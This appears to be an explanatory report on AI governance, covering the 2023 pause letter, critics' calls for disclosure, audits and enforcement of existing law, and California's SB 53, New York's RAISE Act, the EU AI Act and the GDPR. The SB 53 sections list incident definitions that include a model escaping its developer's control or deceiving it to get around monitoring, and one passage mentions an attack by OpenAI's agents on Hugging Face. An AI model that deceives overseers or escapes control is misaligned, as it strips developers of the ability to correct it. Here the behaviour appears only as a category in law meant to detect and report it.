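# Transparency, third-party audit and legal compliance as alternatives to a pause in AI development

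## The 2023 pause letter and the case for rules instead

A pause in AI development is a halt, for a fixed or open-ended time, to training AI models above some level of capability or computing power. To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of text, images and other data through it until it can perform useful tasks. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. The idea of a pause became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In it, the institute asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. Several critics answered that governments should instead make developers disclose what they build, obey existing laws and submit to independent audits. The two sides were closer than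 their tone suggested, because the institute had also asked for independent audits. They disagreed about whether a halt must come before rules, and about which harms matter most.

### What the letter asked for

The institute dated its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce its own). By early May, 27,565 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both of whom the institute had consulted on the draft.

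The signatories called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute added that other AI research could continue, existing products could stay on the market, and the request applied only to the very few companies able to train such models.

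The institute conceded that "more powerful than GPT-4" is not a measurement, and suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy, so that a pause would cover runs above some figure. OpenAI had not published the computing power behind GPT-4, so the institute's policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), had to use an outside estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch. A halt at GPT-4's level therefore could not have started without some disclosure from OpenAI, the only company that knew the figure.

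Under the letter's proposal, labs and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols would be strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would focus their research on making existing systems more accurate, more robust and easier to interpret. They would also help policymakers set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power, label synthetic media, build a system of auditing and certification, and settle who pays when AI causes harm.

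Three weeks later the Future of Life Institute put mandatory third-party auditing first among the brief's seven recommendations. Accredited auditors would test general-purpose models for risks such as use in weapons, and no developer could deploy a high-risk system without their certificate. To get one, a developer would have to show that it had taken suitable measures against the risks and disclose any that remained. The institute contrasted this with the voluntary US federal framework for AI risk, which allowed a company simply to "accept" the risks it created for others. Its second recommendation was that governments grant access to large amounts of computing power for training only after a comprehensive risk assessment. It also wanted strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems, meaning that they would pay for harm even if no one could prove them careless.

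### The replies

The letter's first footnote, offered as evidence that AI poses profound risks, begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the hazards of ever larger language models. Four of the people who wrote it objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), Gebru, Bender and colleagues agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that alarm about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also disliked language that treats software as an agent, because it draws attention away from the companies, and wrote that "accountability properly lies not with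 the artifacts but with their builders."

Gebru and colleagues wanted regulation that enforces transparency. People should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media, and organisations that build AI systems should have to document and disclose their training data and the designs of their models. Companies should be responsible for making their tools safe and for what those tools produce. According to the 2021 paper, documentation makes accountability possible, while people harmed by undocumented data have no recourse. Someone who suspects that a model has learned a prejudice, or was trained on a copyrighted novel, needs a record of its training data. Gebru and colleagues did not name an authority to enforce disclosure or say what should happen if a disclosure revealed a danger.

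The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, called for enforcement of existing laws. In *Confronting Tech Power*, Kak and Myers West (2023) drew on their experience as advisers to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition. They argued that AI companies are already regulated and must follow the laws in effect, so policymakers need not start from nothing. They urged regulators to enforce those laws on generative AI and to require documentation of data and design choices. In remarks that the institute republished, Myers West criticised the pause letter directly, arguing that its focus on hypothetical, long-term risks distracted from the enforcement needed at once.

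Later that year, in Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), AI Now and two other advocacy groups listed the laws they meant: the US statutes against discrimination in housing, credit and employment, consumer protection law, and competition law. Federal officials had already taken a similar position. In April 2023, when the CFPB (the US consumer finance regulator) announced a joint statement by four agencies, the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". For example, US lenders must explain why they turn an applicant down, and the CFPB told them in 2022 that an algorithm's complexity did not excuse them from doing so. Existing credit law therefore requires some transparency about any model that a bank uses to decide who gets a loan.

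Urs Gasser, who studies the governance of technology at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), said in the university's interview *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023) that nobody could enforce a moratorium worldwide, or put the rules that the signatories wanted into effect within six months. He preferred to ban some uses outright, such as autonomous weapons, and to require risk management for the rest, from development through to use, with stricter requirements where the danger is greater. TUM presented this as a case for an "AI technical inspection agency", but Gasser said less about the agency than about its function, which was to carry out independent audits, based on clear legal rules, of the kind that car owners and company accountants already know. He acknowledged that some AI systems change as people use them, which makes them harder to inspect than a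 car, and that experts cannot judge every effect on society.

Industry researchers objected on other grounds. In a recorded conversation, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, supported regulating products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research and development. Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, said a pause would be impossible to implement among competing labs and countries, and named transparency and auditing among the constructive alternatives.

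### Whether rules need a halt first

The Future of Life Institute, Gasser and Ng all recommended audits. The institute also argued that governments work slowly and deliberately while AI companies do not, and that competition puts any company that slows down alone at a disadvantage. A common halt would, in the brief's phrase, "hold the moving target still" while institutions caught up.

This argument is weak when applied to enforcing existing law, because an agency that already has its powers can open a case the same day. Italy's data protection authority opened one against ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, the week of the dispute. The argument is much stronger when applied to audits. Kak and Myers West observed that companies were selling algorithmic audits without clear standards or methods, or an agreed definition of harm. Audits proposed in place of a pause would therefore still have had to be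 developed while training continued.

The Future of Life Institute admitted that its governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months. It mainly hoped that the competing companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely, and it thought that the letter and the pause could also help channel political will towards the slower measures. In its brief, it also described the halt as lasting until labs had protocols that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which is a very demanding condition with no date attached. A reader could fairly take the proposal for either a short pause or an open-ended stop.

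Ng took competition between labs as proof that they would never pause. The institute thought this competition was why all the labs had to be asked at once, since it believed that the companies would like a pause and feared only pausing alone. Neither side had evidence about how labs would behave under a common commitment. Rules on products are easier to enforce in one respect, because a country can set conditions on whatever a company sells within its borders, wherever the company trained it, whereas a developer can avoid a national ban on training by moving the training elsewhere.

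### Which harms

Much of the disagreement was about where the harm comes from. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a reply published in AI Snake Oil, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, takes all its examples from systems already in use. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. Image generators had drawn on artists' work without credit or payment. Pausing new training runs would not fix these problems, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought product safety and consumer protection a better framework, with different rules for a search engine and a medical application. They added that containment would fail because a compressed language model could already run on a 2020 laptop. This is a good argument against trying to recall small models,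 but a weaker objection to pausing the largest training runs, which only a few companies could afford and which were the letter's actual target.

The institute replied that it also cared about present harms and had supported laws against them. It worried particularly that nobody, including the developers, could predict what a more powerful system would be able to do. On that view, a product rule may come too late, because it applies only after the company has built the dangerous system. LeCun answered that nobody can design seatbelts for a car that does not exist, and that human-level AI was not close. Ng put it decades away. Their objection depends heavily on that forecast, and it weakens as people expect human-level AI sooner.

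The camps favoring a pause and favoring rules also overlapped. Kak and Myers West wanted to displace audits as the main response to harmful AI because they feared audits would entrench the industry's power. They recommended bans and moratoria as well as enforcement. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI, told Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, that he liked the idea of a pause and would extend it to systems already deployed.

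Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), signed the letter, and in the same week his organisation sought a halt through existing law. In its FTC complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), CAIDP argued that GPT-4 was biased, deceptive and a risk to public safety, and asked the agency to block further commercial releases. It also sought independent assessments before and after launch, as Meyer reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (2023). CAIDP drew much of its evidence from OpenAI's own disclosures in the system card, a report issued with a model that describes its capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI had acknowledged in the card that GPT-4 could reproduce demeaning stereotypes, and CAIDP cited this to show that the company had released the model knowing the risk.

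### Three instruments and four stages

Disclosure means that a developer tells the public or an authority about its system's data, design, test results, known risks and accidents, but disclosure alone forbids nothing. Legal compliance means obeying the laws that apply to AI companies, including those not written with AI in mind, under threat of action by a regulator or court. In a third-party audit, an outside body makes an assessment against stated criteria, using evidence it can check, and reports its conclusion. The evidence must be checkable because an assessor who has to take the company's word for everything adds little to disclosure.

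Rules can apply to a model at four stages: when a developer collects training data, trains the model, uses it inside the company (to write software, for example), and releases it to customers or the public, though some models are never released.

| Stage | Pause | Disclosure | Legal compliance | Third-party audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | No direct effect | Sources and content of the data | Data protection and copyright law | Check of data records |
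| Training | Stops runs above the threshold | Design, computing power, safety plans | Little beyond the law on the data | Review before or during a run |
| Use inside the company | Prevents use of stronger models that training would have produced | Internal uses and accidents | General law, where the use harms someone | Review with access to staff and systems |
| Release | Prevents release of those models; leaves existing products alone | Test results, known risks, labels on synthetic media | Consumer protection, discrimination and product safety law | Certification beforehand, checks afterwards |

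A pause stops training directly, and its later effects follow because the model has not been built. Existing law is most useful before and after training, when a company has taken people's data or its product has misled customers. Between those stages, disclosure and audit can reach the developer, but only as far as the law requires or the company agrees. The Accountable Tech framework would close that gap by requiring companies to prove at each phase that their systems are not harmful, an approach borrowed from drug regulation. A developer that could not prove this would have to stop, so strict enough rules would come close to a pause for that company.

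No general pause followed. As of 30 May 2023, the institute saw no sign of a pause or even a slowdown (*FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps*, 2023). The idea came up again in 2026, when leaders of AI companies themselves proposed slowing development.

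## What developers must disclose, and what they do disclose

When Gebru and colleagues called in 2023 for AI companies to document their data and models, US law left this almost entirely to the companies. By December 2026, California and the European Union had disclosure laws in force, and New York and Illinois had passed laws that take effect in 2027. Under these laws, a developer must publish a safety framework (its account of how it assesses and limits severe risks), report on each model at release, describe its training data, notify an authority of serious accidents, and not punish staff who report dangers. Most of the duties apply only to models trained with a very large amount of computing power. In December 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, disclosed that most of its models that year fell below California's threshold.

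### The laws and their status

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a broader bill on severe AI risks. Newsom also convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended "trust but verify". A California Assembly analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch" way of carrying out that advice. By then, legislators had removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue at which the strictest duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

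The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the Act with SB 53. The amended text, published in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), no longer contains the ban on release and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

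Illinois followed with SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, lists the law's disclosure duties: a published framework with annual updates, reports before the release of new or modified models, and summaries of risk assessments. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. A separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers to document their training data since January 2026.

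Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed disclosure duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, explains how companies can meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", and his later policy framework called for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. DWT thought the California and New York laws could be prime targets, and another law firm, Skadden, warned in *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) of a Justice Department challenge to the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot overturn a state law, which takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. SB 53 includes a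 clause that withdraws it wherever federal law preempts it.

The states were still implementing their AI laws in November 2026. New York opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

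| Duty | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers publish one and review it yearly | The same, "in detail" | Signatories of the Code send one to the EU's AI Office |
| Report at release | All frontier developers publish one; large ones add risk assessments | The same | Documentation for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model |
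| Training data | Public documentation under AB 2013 | No duty in the RAISE Act | Public summary on an official template |
| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Staff who report dangers | Protection from retaliation, mainly for safety staff | No protection in the RAISE Act | General EU whistleblower law |

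### Safety frameworks and release reports

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines as anyone who has trained a general AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has started training one meant to pass that figure (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws). An operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a hundred trillion trillion. A frontier developer whose group took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has considerably more obligations.

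Only large frontier developers must write a safety framework. It must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. These requirements concern "catastrophic risk", which is defined narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and it must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes the harms that worried Gebru and colleagues, such as the exploitation of workers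 and the mass taking of data.

California law lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and does not set a level of danger at which a company must stop. A large frontier developer must comply with the framework it has published, and the state's attorney general can sue if it does not. But a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could lawfully weaken a safeguard, release a model and explain the change afterwards.

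New York's wording is slightly more demanding. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each topic, while California requires only a description of the company's approach. New York also gave the office that runs the Act a general power to write rules, which California's agency does not have. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that the office made its first full-time appointment in September 2026. Governor Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch".

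Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and pay a share of the office's costs. The filing requirement resembles a licence, but the bill text at the New York State Senate itself requires only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts in the statement. The office prescribes the form and can ask for more, so it will decide whether developers must disclose anything about their models.

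A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. Developers below the revenue threshold need only give a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can put all of this in a system card, which the leading companies were already publishing.

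California's deadline for publishing the risk assessment is "before, or concurrently with" release, so a company can publish it at the same time as the model, leaving outsiders no time to object first. Signatories to the EU Code send the AI Office a safety report before they put a model with systemic risk on the market. The EU therefore relies more on private review by a regulator, while California relies more on the public reading what companies post online.

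A company that never releases a model does not have to produce a transparency report on it. California's SB 53 partly covers this gap by requiring large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company notifies the office of another reasonable schedule. In New York, the state office that receives the summaries has to agree to a different schedule. Both states exempt these summaries from public records requests, so the public learns nothing from them directly. They are still the main disclosure about the stage between training and release, which existing law barely covers.

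### Training data

AB 2013 applies to far more companies than SB 53, because it has no threshold for revenue or computing power. According to the legislature's digest in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the developer of any generative AI system released since the start of 2022 must post documentation of the training data on its website before it makes the system, or a substantial modification of it, available to Californians. The documentation must cover matters such as where the data came from, whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work, whether the company bought or licensed it, and when the company collected it. Systems that serve only security, aircraft operation or national defence are exempt.

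In Europe, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but not from this one. The template requires providers to name the large public datasets they used and the web domains from which they took the most text.

Neither law gives people the record that the 2021 *Stochastic Parrots* paper described. A novelist can learn that a company trained on books, or on a particular website, and still not know whether her own novel was included. The summaries are more useful to a regulator or a lawyer deciding what to investigate next. Companies also publish them after they have collected the data and trained the model, and AB 2013 does not apply to a model that a company does not release.

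### Incidents and staff

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York allows 72 hours from when the company determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. Members of the public can submit reports in both states.

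Both laws use the same four definitions of an incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

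The threshold for reporting is therefore high. If a rival government stole the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the theft would not in itself meet the first definition. An AI system that broke into a company without human supervision and caused $200 million in damage would not meet the second, which requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Only the definition about deception clearly covers a near miss. Aviation authorities learn a lot from near misses, and an incident system that mostly collects reports after casualties will gather much less information. Europe's Code requires reports at a lower level of harm, with deadlines of two to fifteen days, the shortest being for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

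The public sees even less, because both states exempt the incident reports from public records law. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year from 1 January 2027, and New York's office must do the same from 2028. Outsiders therefore had no official count of incidents throughout SB 53's first year.

Regulators may also hear from a company's own staff. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing an employee who reports a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. If the employee shows in court that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing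 evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter.

These protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds training software and notices something alarming would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct, but much of what SB 53 covers is dangerous without being illegal. The RAISE Act contains no staff protections.

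### Models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published data on how the company's models had improved (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models had advanced the state of the art. According to a LessWrong post (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

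That clarification matters because SB 53 also counts later training. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the law's threshold of 10²⁶. Anthropic counts operations the same way the statute does, so most of its 2026 models were not frontier models under the law.

Anthropic itself may still be a frontier developer. The definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, and nothing in it ends that status, so one model above the line is enough. Kaplan spoke only of most models, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, pointed out that this is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the line. If any Anthropic model is, California requires the company to have a safety framework and to report on that model at its release and after any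 incident. Otherwise, SB 53 does not apply to Anthropic, whatever its revenue, unless the company is training a model meant to cross the line.

For a company that has crossed the line once, SB 53's duties divide as follows:

| Duty | Model above 10²⁶ | Same company's model below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Applies | Does not apply |
| Report at release | Required | Not required |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Required of large developers | Not required |
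| Incident report | Required | Encouraged only |
| Staff protection | Applies | Applies |

The law protects staff who report catastrophic risks from "foundation models", a term for general AI models of any size, while the rest of the law applies to frontier models. An Anthropic safety researcher who reported a catastrophic risk from a smaller Claude model would be protected, but the company would not have to report the resulting accident.

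Other laws still apply to the smaller models. AB 2013 requires developers to document their training data regardless of the model's size. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's figure, so the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would have no duties at release under SB 53 but would face the EU's heaviest ones. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure as California, so it will exclude the same models.

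New York's original RAISE Act also covered certain distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing power, according to *New York's RAISE Act*, from the legal news service Mondaq. Distillation uses a strong model's output to train a smaller model to match it, and it is one way to get high capability from a modest training run. The amended Act omits this category. Neither state's definition makes clear whether the larger model's computing power counts towards the smaller model's total.

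Researchers had warned of this problem well before SB 53 passed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) described computing power as an imperfect proxy for risk and predicted that any fixed threshold would gradually weaken as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would pass the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. On that forecast, the main difficulty would be too many models passing the threshold, whereas Anthropic's figures suggest that some of the most capable models might never reach it.

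According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that it had left the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face outside regulation. The second claim is hard to check, since he also acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expected this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible than most that companies make about their own regulation.

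A threshold of 10²⁵ would bring many Claude models back under the law, but the same drift would eventually make it ineffective too. McCandlish therefore wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of each training run. Capability is closer to what people fear, but a developer can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, whereas it can calculate the computing power for a run before the run begins. A simpler remedy, suggested by SB 53's staff protections, is to attach duties to the company instead of the model. Once a company qualified as a frontier developer, it would report on every general model it released.

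Enforcement is also weaker because companies usually keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons, and SB 53 does not require them to publish it. When a company releases a model without a transparency report, outsiders cannot tell whether it has broken the law or stayed below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Life Institute had the same difficulty with GPT-4 in 2023.

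### What companies publish

The longest record of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company earns a point only for information it makes public. The average was 37 in October 2023 and rose to 58 in May 2024. It then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power they used, and the effects of their models after release.

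The fall in the index may not be due to growing secrecy alone, because the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and added companies, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that voluntary transparency improves on its own. The index also dates from before SB 53 and AB 2013 took effect, so it describes what companies disclosed when almost nothing compelled them to. The new laws only lightly address several of the areas where companies scored worst. For example, a company could comply fully with SB 53 without publishing anything about the computing power used for its models.

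Some of the most informative disclosures of 2026 went beyond what the law required. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's figures and said that labs rarely share such data. Both men presented the data as a possible basis for pacing, a deliberate slowing of AI progress. Pachocki proposed that companies commit not to pass common limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

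These disclosures cover training and the internal use of AI, the areas where SB 53 requires companies to publish the least. They also show the limits of relying on goodwill, because Anthropic chose the measures, the timing and the level of detail, and could stop publishing next year without breaking any law.

### Whether disclosure leads to accountability

Publishing information does not by itself make anyone act on it. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues call transparency a "half measure", a policy too weak or too procedural for the risk it addresses. They argue that people can see into a system without understanding it, and that understanding it does not repair the harm it has done, so people also need legal rights and remedies. They make the same criticism of audits, assessments and certifications, which they think companies have often turned into box-checking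 in the privacy field.

Their deeper worry is that a law requiring disclosure can persuade the public and legislators that a problem has been dealt with, so that nobody asks whether a company should build a particular system at all. Hartzog and colleagues regard transparency as necessary but object to stopping there. They want lawmakers to set substantive limits, including duties of loyalty and care towards the people AI systems affect, and outright bans on the most dangerous designs and uses.

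This criticism applies only partly to SB 53, because a large frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk or breaks its own safety framework faces a civil penalty. A smaller company with a frontier model must report incidents and must not mislead the public about the model's risks, but the law's penalty section does not mention such companies.

Violations are also hard to find. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough". The yearly audit in Illinois most directly addresses the lack of systematic checks.

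Companies object that disclosure can reveal trade secrets. At the end of 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would take its property by forcing it to publish details about its training data. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Neither statute requires them to routinely send the full text to the state.

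Secrecy limited the evidence published in a voluntary assessment from November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR wrote that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could "accelerate other AI developers".

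This reason deserves more weight than ordinary commercial secrecy. Someone who wants AI development to slow down should not want one company's research methods published where every competitor can use them. But readers of the report must trust METR's judgement on evidence they cannot see. Confidential disclosure to a public authority would avoid both problems, if the authority has staff who can understand what they receive. The quarterly summaries of internal risk are already disclosed this way, although they contain much less than the underlying evidence.

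The best-developed defence of SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute. It starts from an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may fix bad rules in place for a technology that soon changes, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. The paper's answer is disclosure, in which companies reveal what they know about risks and safeguards, government bodies check it, and later laws can draw on the results. John Bailey makes a related case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

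Singer and colleagues do not think SB 53 is sufficient. They write that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models, fuller information on serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will take over AI research entirely. Since finishing the work, one of them has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, so these two have practical knowledge but also some interest in the law's success.

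Their argument depends on legislators using the evidence, and the states' record on this is mixed. Illinois took California's model and added audits, which is the kind of progress Singer and colleagues expect. New York dropped a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and adopted California's disclosure rules instead, much as Hartzog and colleagues would have feared. Disclosure also takes time to lead to rules, and developers keep training more capable models in the meantime.

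SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, including the 10²⁶ threshold, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider whether a company can know before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Anthropic's disclosure is strong evidence that the current threshold misses capable models. But the department can only recommend a new threshold, and the legislature would have to pass it.

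## Data protection and privacy law applied to AI models

Data protection law limits what data a developer may collect, while disclosure laws only require it to describe its training data. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how organisations handle personal data since 2018. Personal data means any information about a person who is identified or could be. A large scrape of the web contains such information about millions of people, so the GDPR applies as soon as a developer starts downloading pages. National regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide yearly turnover, order it to stop using the data and, in serious cases, make it delete a model. Italy's regulator used its powers against ChatGPT in 2023.

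On paper, these powers are stronger than anything in SB 53. But they exist to protect people's control over their personal information, and they do not depend on whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

### What the GDPR requires at each step

Under the GDPR, a developer needs one of six lawful bases before it collects personal data. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national regulators agree on common readings of the law, issued its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. According to the guidelines, consent will rarely be available, because a company that scrapes the web has no contact with the people whose data it takes. Publishing something online is not consent to scraping either. Most developers therefore rely on legitimate interest, which allows a company to use personal data without consent if its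 need for the data outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The guidelines may still change, since the public could comment on them until 30 October, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping*, a notice from Iceland's regulator, Persónuvernd.

A developer that gets someone's data from a third party must also normally tell that person, but it can skip individual notices where they would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In one EDPB example, a developer collects posts going back twenty years, with no names attached. It has no practical way to reach the people who wrote them, so it may publish a general notice. In another, a developer trains a model on two years of discussion in a closed group of 5,000 people. It has their names and email addresses and must write to each of them.

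A general notice has to name the sources as fully as possible. The EDPB also recommends, but does not require, publishing a searchable list of the scraped web addresses, with dates. A blogger could use such a list to check whether a developer had scraped her site. The training-data summaries under California's AB 2013 and the EU AI Act often don't contain enough detail for this.

Personal data must be accurate, and the EDPB applies this to a model's output as well as its training data. Its advice is mostly about the training data. It recommends that developers scrape official, well-maintained sources, record the date and check samples. These steps help less with a language model than with a database, because a model generates probable text and can merge true facts about two people with the same name into a false statement about one of them. There is also no single entry for the company to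 correct.

People have the right to see the data a company holds about them, to object to its use and to have it erased, but those who don't know that a company scraped their posts will not use these rights. A company that has no need to know who is in its dataset does not have to identify people just to answer their requests, so someone asking for access or erasure usually has to supply a username or web address that leads to the data. An objection must be based on the person's own situation, and the company can refuse it by showing compelling grounds that override the person's interests. These rights are much easier to honour in a dataset than in a trained model.

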